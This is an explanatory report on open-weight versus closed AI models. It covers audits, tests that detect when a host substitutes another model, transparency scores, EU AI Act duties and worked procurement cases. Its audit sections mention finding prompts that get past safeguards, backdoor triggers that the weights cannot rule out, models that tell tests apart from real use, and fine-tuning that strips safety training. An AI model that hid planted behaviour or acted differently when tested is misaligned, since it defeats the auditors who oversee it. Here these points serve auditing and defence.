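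*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. With the weights, auditors can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to find prompts that get round the safeguards. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, and fine-tune it to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. The paper also recommends giving auditors the developer's documents, data and internal test results, because these help them decide what to look for.

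*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Such access provides direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model, and is less risky for the developer than handing over the weights. Auditors can also repeat their queries as often as they like. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because both accept that some audits need more than this minimum. A hospital that wants to know how often a summariser leaves out allergies would learn more from checking 1,000 summaries than from studying the weights, but those checks could miss a rare behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

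Later evidence supports Casper and colleagues' claims about testing much more than their claims about inspection. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a black-box test less reassuring. Fine-tuning has also become a practical safety test. Before OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models, it fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. Anyone with the weights can repeat this kind of test and try to draw out more harmful capability, which users of a black-box model cannot do.

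Inspecting a model's internal calculations has so far been less useful. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which tools for doing this helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour. But in February 2026 they still considered these methods uncommon and not known to work as well as other kinds of evaluation.

Auditors can't prove from the weights alone that a model contains no planted behaviour. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 2.1 million billion possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 67 years. Auditors with the weights can search far more efficiently than this, but if they find nothing, the trigger may be longer than they assumed or cause a behaviour they weren't looking for.

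Training data could help, because it would include the examples that taught the model to respond to the trigger, but a developer who planted the behaviour would be unlikely to publish them. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can confirm that the hospital's copy of the weights is identical to the developer's. This rules out tampering along the way, but not tampering by the developer. If another company has tuned the model, an auditor can compare its weights with the original and see which numbers changed, but cannot easily tell what the changes do. The hospital therefore needs checks outside the model, such as a separate program that compares the allergies in each note with those in the summary.

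### Is the host running the model it advertises?

A host can save money by storing the weights less precisely, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Customers may not notice, because they see only the answers. Hosts also differ for honest reasons. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences in hosts' text-length limits, safety filters and number formats, and concludes that customers cannot tell from a model's name alone what they will get.

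Services that run the same model can differ greatly in accuracy and speed. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% on a programming test and from 41.5% to 51.0% on a mathematics test. The fastest service produced text 12 times as fast as the slowest.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes. The tester runs the original weights on a trusted machine, then sends each prompt about ten times to both the trusted copy and the host. The model's output is partly random, so the answers will vary even if the host has changed nothing. The test therefore checks whether answers differ more between the two sets than within each set.

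To compare two answers, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then

average match within the trusted answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If trusted answers match one another at 20 positions on average, the host's answers match one another at 22, and a trusted answer matches a host's answer at 15, the distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If almost none of the random splits gives a distance as large as 12, the host is probably running a different model or running the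 same model differently.

In simulations with about 25 prompts, the test typically caught 77.4% of changes, such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks in the text. It could often detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference most customers would not care about.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

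A service can be flagged without being worse or dishonest. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers varied less. In one example, all three of its continuations of a text named the same publisher and year. A different setting could cause this without changing the weights. Services whose answers differed more in this test tended to differ more in programming accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

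The main difficulty for such tests is now the settings that honest hosts change. Hosts often add a system prompt, and *AgentProv* (2026) found that this makes text-based tests wrongly indicate that an honest host is using another model. It instead compares which tools, such as web search or running a program, a model chooses in a set of situations. This method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

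Dishonest hosts can also make detection harder by replacing only some of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) mentions random substitution as one way to do this. For each prompt, the paper's test needs only one answer from the host, and the tester ranks it among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. An honest host's answers should fall evenly across the ranks.

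TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) focuses on partial substitution, where a host answers some requests with a cheaper model. The tester calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, compared with what that model would normally write. An unusual setting shifts all the scores together, so the tester first corrects for that shift. Answers from a cheaper model should still stand out. If more answers stand out than the tester would expect from any of 16 to 19 honest configurations, the test flags the host.

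When the host secretly sent 10% of 200 requests to another model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for each of 26 honest services. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on the tester's own chip. TokenRhythm adapted the two earlier tests for the comparison, and those versions detected nothing at this level of substitution.

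However, API-TAIL is poor at detecting swaps between releases of the same model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform, the test never detected a 10% substitution under ordinary user settings, and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Customers are also least likely to notice small upgrades and downgrades within a model family themselves.

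Checking is much easier when the host cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the host and the tester use the same random seed, so an honest host's output should almost exactly match the predictions of the tester's own copy of the model. This method detects weights compressed to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. The hardware-isolated computing that can protect a hospital's notes could also provide a signed statement of which weights are running.

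Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the weights, so released weights help even customers who never run the model themselves. A hospital that uses a hosted copy of Inkling can hire an auditor to check the host. If the hospital has tuned the model and downloaded its adapter, the auditor can check that version too. Developers can also help. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls releasing a model "only half the battle", so alongside Kimi K2.6 Moonshot published a free checking tool and its own scores on three tests for comparison.

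Customers of closed models have fewer options, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own API. Zhang and colleagues did this for 24 services and found that 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, while another three differed substantially from the official model. They point out that such evidence supports a suspicion that a service has substituted another model, but cannot prove which model it runs.

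If only the developer hosts a model, customers can at least detect when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sends a single token and records the probabilities of the possible next tokens. This is enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, but only some APIs return the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text that the model returns. It looks for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely answers, because even a slight change to the model can alter which one it favours. This method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier ones. A hospital could run such a check every night and retest its summaries whenever the result changed.

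Outsiders can also check a service without the weights by comparing it with other hosts of the same model. *Forty Questions* (2026) did this for 104 services offering 14 open models, sending each service 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each. The whole test cost $7.20, which any customer could afford, but a change that most hosts had made would look normal.

### Do companies that release weights disclose more?

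The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how they handle misuse. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the questions became stricter.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones. The published scores average about 50 and 35, respectively. But most of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open-weight average drops to about 39. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although their models are among the most widely used open-weight ones. Writer, which offers its flagship model only through an API, was among the top three.

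Releasing weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will disclose anything else. Wan and colleagues suggest that how much a company prioritises transparency matters more. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM and Writer, scored well above those that sell to consumers.

The scores also depend partly on how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and they tended to score higher. The index team gathered the information on DeepSeek, Alibaba and four others itself, so it may have missed something, although it gave every company a chance to respond. The index covers only companies, so it excludes non-profit developers such as Ai2.

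### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

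Providers of some open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but they don't have to publish the training data.

The licence also has to qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require it to let anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It may require users to credit the developer or share their own versions on similar terms, and it may include proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk. A limit on commercial use, a ban on redistribution or a threshold based on the number of users disqualifies it.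 The table applies these rules to licences from earlier in the report.

| Licence | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **MIT, Apache 2.0** | Yes | Anyone may use the model for any purpose |
| **Llama 3** | No | Companies above a number of users need Meta's permission |
| **Kimi K3** | No | Some companies need a separate commercial agreement |
| **MiniMax M2.7** | No | Commercial users need authorisation |
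| **GLM-5.3** | Probably not | The security review has a safety purpose, but it depends on a company's revenue, not on a risky use |

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence. The law presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The developers of the most powerful open-weight models therefore gain little from the exemption.

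The guidelines justify the exemption partly by the transparency of open-source models, but this reasoning is weak. A hospital cannot learn from published weights where the training data came from or how the developer tested the model, and the exemption removes the documentation that would cover both. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's low scores in the Transparency Index suggest that developers may not provide this information voluntarily.

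Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Under the guidelines, the usual threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the thresholds. Suppose the hospital tunes a 27-billion-weight model on 3,000 examples of 4,500 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so one pass through the examples takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations. Even the lower threshold is about 15,000 times higher. A company that did cross it would mostly have to document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the company would take on the full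 set of duties for such models.

The hospital is still responsible for its summariser even if it stays below the threshold. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products built on a model, and a company that puts one into service may be the system's provider. If a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, for example in the licence, and a company builds it into a product there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the provider of the model itself.

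The duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces them from 2 August 2026, including through fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

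The main objection to released weights is that the developer loses control of them. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, close an account, and fix a flaw for every customer at once. The developer of a downloadable model cannot see what people do with their copies. Bengio and colleagues note that websites such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere. If Moonshot corrected a serious fault in Kimi K3, it could not make hospitals install the new version.

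People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, sometimes by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to reveal the damage. It also mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbids. Attackers can even look for weaknesses in an open model and then try to exploit them in a similar closed one.

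Released weights make it easier for someone investigating harm to examine the model, but harder to find out who used it. If a criminal plans a fraud with a downloaded model, anyone can study the model, but there may be no record of the user. Anthropic may have account records if the criminal used Claude, but outsiders cannot study its weights.

Supporters of release answer that outside scrutiny makes models safer, because many more people can look for faults in a public model, including people the developer would never have invited. Bengio and colleagues agree that harmful flaws are more likely to be found this way, though this is not guaranteed.

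Outsiders can scrutinise a model without a public release. A developer can give auditors full access under secure conditions, as Casper and colleagues recommend, or release the model to gradually larger groups. But the developer then chooses who examines the model. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test their models before release. Private access would be a much better substitute for public release if a regulator chose the auditors.

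Developers can also make released models less dangerous by removing harmful material from the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can protect against later misuse ten times as well as safeguards added after training. But it may also remove useful knowledge. For example, a model that has never learned about dangerous viruses may be less helpful to a hospital's infection specialists.

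Whether release is worth the risk depends mostly on what the model can do that existing public models cannot. Releasing another mid-sized model that summarises notes adds very little danger and gives its users privacy and the freedom to test it. For a model that could give real help with a biological attack, private audits are better than release, because a mistaken release would be permanent. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that developers release powerful models only after showing that they can manage the risks.

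Comparing each new model only with those already available can miss a large increase in risk that builds up through many small ones. There is also little time to gather evidence. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, researchers who discover a dangerous ability in a closed model have only a few months to prepare before people can download a model with the same ability.

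## Choosing a model: the order of questions and four worked cases

Agrawal and Mayer provide a decision tree for choosing among their four types of model, from open to closed. Open models are the default, so anyone who picks a gray-box or black-box model needs a reason. In federated learning, convenience is rarely a good enough reason, but a model with a restrictive licence is acceptable if the participants can work within the licence's limits.

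This default suits hospitals that want to tune a model together, because they have already decided that their notes must stay in-house. A law firm or town council may not have decided this about its own data, so it needs a longer list of questions.

### Six questions in order

An option here means a model together with the place where it runs. Inkling on a hospital's own server and Inkling on Tinker are two options, and the first question can rule out one but not the other.

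| Question | What rules an option out | What only counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| **May the data leave?** | A law, contract or policy forbids the host to read them | The host's terms are acceptable now but could change |
| **Can we run the weights?** | No machine within the budget can hold the model | The chips would stand idle for most of the day |
| **Does the licence fit the planned use and its growth?** | It forbids the use, or the developer refuses a necessary agreement | It has a display rule, or a threshold that is years away |
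| **How deeply must we change the model?** | The service lacks the only tuning method that works | The user cannot take the tuned weights away |
| **Who will need to check it?** | A court or auditor must have something the option cannot provide | Checking is possible but relies on the developer's word |
| **Is the quality sufficient?** | The model falls below a minimum set in advance | It passes, but another model does better |

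The second question matters only if the user would run the model themselves. If the answer is no, a smaller model or a hosting provider may still work.

To answer the first question, the buyer has to find the law, clause or policy that applies and read what it forbids. People often answer too quickly that their data are confidential, but most organisations already send confidential data to payroll companies and cloud services under contract. The third question requires a forecast of users and revenue over the next few years, and some thought about who might acquire the company.

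Quality comes last because testing takes the most work, and it makes sense to test only the options that are left. If none is good enough, the buyer has to change an earlier answer, for example by buying a better machine, or leave the task to people.

The questions apply to each task separately, because an organisation can use several models. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, describes the software company SmartBear testing which prompts it could move to open-weight models. A hospital could likewise process patient notes with a local model and draft job advertisements with a closed one.

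### What closed models offer

Agrawal and Mayer consider four arguments for black-box models: they perform better, cost less to operate, are easier to use, and come with safeguards and legal compliance built in.

Agrawal and Mayer reply to concerns about performance that open models can overtake closed ones after tuning. Most of the studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024, and the reply works better for narrow tasks than for broad ones. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model reliably met the group's standards, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

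Customers also still pay much more for closed models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's service for passing requests to many different models, but received only 14% of the estimated spending. The average token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much. Habit may explain some of this, but many customers evidently think the better models are worth the price for some work.

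Agrawal and Mayer answer the argument about cost with studies in which local models were cheaper. A small model can be cheaper to run locally if it is in constant use. But the earlier calculations for Kimi K3 are strong evidence that a very large model would cost more to run locally at a hospital's volume.

Their replies on ease of use are also rather weak. They mention unpredictable response times, limits on text length, and terms that exclude some countries. None of these points addresses the problem of a firm that has nobody to update a server or replace a failed graphics card, which the provider does when the model is closed.

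Simple prompts can get around the safeguards of closed models, as Agrawal and Mayer note, but open models may have weaker ones. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. A chatbot open to the public might need to block such questions, but a summariser for doctors hardly needs to.

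Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead in some areas by training directly on user feedback. It predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, which would include summarising discharge notes.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Closed developers may have had equally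 good models in private before they released them, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger.

Other tests show different gaps between open and closed models. Epoch AI has a general index and a separate one for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open and closed models on the cybersecurity index in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another test, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

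| What the test covers | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **General ability** (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| **General ability** (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| **General ability** (Epoch AI) | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| **Cybersecurity** (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| **Cybersecurity** (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
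| **Furniture assembly** (Epoch AI) | The best in the test | About 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. The result depends on the model and the choice of tests. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

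Developers can also widen the gap between a model's abilities on purpose. Moonshot AI, for example, reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so a low cybersecurity score would be weak evidence of how well the model reads a contract.

Tests with public questions may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Some developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models for that kind of test.

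The 93-day gap applies only to users who can run K3.1 Pro or find a host for it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion weights, which need about 1,500 GB of memory even at half a byte each. A hospital with one graphics card has to use a much smaller model and accept a larger gap. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the leading models within a year.

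Even a one-year gap may not matter. If last year's best models already copied every allergy and dose correctly from a discharge note, this year's cannot do that part any better. The gap matters most for tasks that the best models have only just learned to do or still often get wrong.

### Testing on one's own work

Companies get very different results from their own tests. The open-weight models failed Epoch AI's tasks. But in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) quotes the chief executive of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, who says the company gets "almost the same accuracy and precision" from open-weight and leading closed models on business tasks. Both results can be right, because answering a routine support request is much easier than designing an experiment.

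A buyer should therefore test with examples of its own work, including rare and badly written ones, and set the minimum acceptable score before seeing any results. The judges should not know which model wrote each answer. They should count dangerous mistakes separately from clumsy wording, because an average score can hide a missing allergy if most of the writing is good.

The number of test examples matters more than most buyers expect. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n examples, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 200 summaries with no serious mistakes, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A hospital that wants to rule out a rate above 0.5% needs about 600 summaries, all without a serious mistake.

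Comparing two models on the same examples takes similar care. Suppose both get 270 of 300 summaries right, model A alone gets another 20 right, and model B alone gets the other 10. If the models were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten. The hospital should test both models on more notes or choose on other grounds.

A hospital that is not allowed to send its notes to a provider can test closed models on invented notes. If a closed model does far better than the local one, the hospital knows how much quality it loses by following its privacy rule.

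### Three hospitals tuning together

Three hospitals have 10,000 discharge notes between them, each with a good summary. Their data-protection rules forbid outside companies from reading the notes. Each hospital has a small technical team and a server with one 80 GB graphics card.

The first question rules out GPT, Claude, Tinker and every other hosted service. The second rules out K3.1 Pro, which is about 19 times too large for the card. Qwen3.8-27B fits, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets the hospitals exchange tuned versions in every round. Adapters should be enough for this task, and the card has enough memory to train them.

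The hospitals set aside 600 notes for testing and agree that at most 2% of summaries may contain a serious mistake. Tuning reduces the number of summaries with serious mistakes from 24 (4%) to 3 (0.5%). Allowing for chance, the true rate after tuning is probably below 1.5%. The hospitals choose Qwen3.8-27B, have a doctor approve every summary, and use the protections for shared updates described earlier.

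The released weights were the deciding factor in this case. Alibaba discloses little about the model's training data, which is a drawback, but nobody has asked the hospitals for that information. The hospitals should reverse the choice if their rules change to let a host process the notes under contract, because one host could then tune a larger model on all the notes at once.

### A start-up close to a licence threshold

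A start-up runs open-weight models on rented chips and sells access to them. Its revenue over the past 12 months was $16 million, mostly from Kimi K3, and it is growing by 3% a month. At that rate its 12-month revenue will pass $20 million in the eighth month from now, and K3's licence will then require an agreement with Moonshot. Limiting K3 to a few customers would not remove the requirement, which covers any commercial use by a company above that threshold.

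The first question doesn't help the start-up choose, because customers send it their data whichever model it uses. It already has the chips, so the relevant difference between the options is the licence. GLM-5.3 has a similar condition, but only for groups with more than $10 billion in revenue.

The start-up asks Moonshot for terms, and Moonshot wants 15% of the revenue from K3. In a trial, customers who account for 8% of that revenue refuse to move to GLM-5.3. The table assumes the two models cost the same to run per dollar of sales.

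| First year after the threshold | Sign with Moonshot | Switch to GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue from the model** | $15.0 million | $13.8 million |
| **Left after running costs (25%)** | $3.75 million | $3.45 million |
| **Moonshot's share** | $2.25 million | None |
| **Cost of switching** | None | $0.40 million |
| **Remaining** | $1.50 million | $3.05 million |

The start-up switches. It needs three months to move its customers, so it should begin by the fourth month and leave some time for delays. Waiting would also weaken its position, because once it passes the threshold, Moonshot could refuse an agreement and leave it with nothing to sell.

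The licence on the weights decided this choice. An offer from Moonshot below about 5% of K3 revenue would reverse it for the first year. A sale to a very large cloud company would also mean reconsidering it, because the buyer's revenue could trigger GLM-5.3's security review.

### A benefits office that must explain its decisions

A city's housing-benefit office receives 40,000 applications a year and must give reasons for every refusal. Applicants have two years to appeal. The office wants a model to read the letters, payslips and tenancy agreements that applicants send in.

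The design of the system matters more here than the choice of model. If a model recommended "refuse", the office would have to explain a calculation that nobody can yet follow reliably. The office therefore uses the model only to extract facts, such as income and rent. An official checks them against the documents, and an ordinary program applies the legal rules. The office can then explain a refusal by citing the rules and the checked facts.

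Applicants' papers may go to an approved host, so the first question does not rule out closed models. The fifth question does, because the office wants to be able to rerun a disputed application two years later on exactly the same model, and no provider will promise to keep one available that long. The office therefore needs a model whose weights it can save. Two that fit on its server are Qwen3.8-27B and a 32-billion-weight version of Olmo, whose training data are public.

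Qwen extracts every fact correctly from 97.5% of 1,000 past applications, and Olmo from 96.5%. Both meet the 95% minimum the office had set. Olmo's extra mistakes would affect about 400 more applications a year. If an official needs ten minutes to correct each application, the corrections would take about 67 hours a year.

The office chooses Olmo and accepts those hours because the model is easier to check. If it keeps misreading documents from one group of applicants, investigators can use the public training data to find out whether such documents were rare in its training, though they can't use the data to explain why it misread one payslip. The office also saves the prompt, the extracted facts and the official's corrections for each application, since an appeal will more often depend on these than on anything inside the model. A European authority would have further duties for the finished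 system, whichever model it used.

Both models made the shortlist because their weights are released, and the one chosen also has open training data. If the city's auditors have neither the staff nor the budget to search that data, and no university or campaign group is likely to do so, the office should choose Qwen instead and save the 67 hours.

### A small firm with no machines

A firm of 12 building surveyors writes 600 reports a month from site notes. It has laptops and no technical staff. Its contracts with clients allow it to use outside software companies that keep the material confidential and do not train models on it.

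Each report takes about 3,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists both K3.1 Pro and the closed model GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The firm would pay $12.60 a month for either model, or $25.20 for Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much. Renting even one older graphics card all month would cost about $1,170, and someone would have to look after it.

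Prices are so low that the surveyors' time matters far more. The firm has all three models draft 60 past reports, and a surveyor corrects the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. Correcting an Opus draft takes six minutes on average, compared with about seven and a half for the others. At 600 reports a month, Opus saves 15 hours, worth $750 at $50 an hour. The firm chooses Opus, a black-box model, and adapts it with a carefully written prompt.

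This choice also depended on whether the firm needed the weights, and it does not. Renting a card would cost less than using Opus only above about 28,000 reports a month, and only if one card could handle that many. If a large client forbade outside processing, the firm would need to run a small model on its own machine, at least for that client's reports.

The result would also change if the drafts were equally good. The firm should then prefer K3.1 Pro, because it costs no more than GPT-6.1 Sol and other companies can host it, subject to its licence.

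### Common mistakes and their signs

Treating "open" as private is probably the most dangerous mistake, because nothing appears to go wrong. A project plan describes the model as open, everyone assumes that the data stay inside the hospital, and the program sends each note to an outside host. A bill charged by the token is a good sign that this is happening, because the company charging for the tokens is processing them. Another sign is that someone had to create an account and copy a secret key into the program. To be certain, the hospital can disconnect the server from the internet and see whether the summaries still arrive.

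Reading the licence might take an afternoon, but some teams do it only after tuning, usually because an engineer downloaded a model for an experiment that turned into a product. The lawyers then don't learn which model was used until the launch is announced, and nobody has a dated copy of the licence. If the terms don't fit the product, the team has to start again with another model.

A company can also give up money or quality for openness it never uses. It may rent eight chips to run a model that handles a few hundred requests a day, or accept a weaker model to get training data that nobody will search. A company can check this by asking who will use each released part, and when. "Our auditor, in the yearly review" is a good answer. If the answer is only that it might be useful one day, that is a reason to choose a model with released weights when it costs no more, but not to pay much extra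 for it.

The last mistake is having no way to switch providers. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, considers being locked into one provider a greater risk to a business than choosing the wrong kind of model. Falconer works for the software company Confluent, but the point is sound. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Reflection, puts three providers' combined share of American businesses' API use at about 88%, so trouble at one of them would affect many customers at once.

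Open weights help only once they are available and someone else is ready to run them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot paused new sign-ups for Kimi K3 in July 2026, before it had released the weights. In the meantime, a business that had planned its launch around K3 could not switch to another host.

A company without an exit plan usually keeps its prompts and test examples only in the provider's system, and no one at the company can name a second model that has passed its tests. The surveyors can avoid this with little effort by storing their prompt and 60 test reports on their own computers and trying another model on them every few months. They would then know how much longer each report would take if they had to switch right away.
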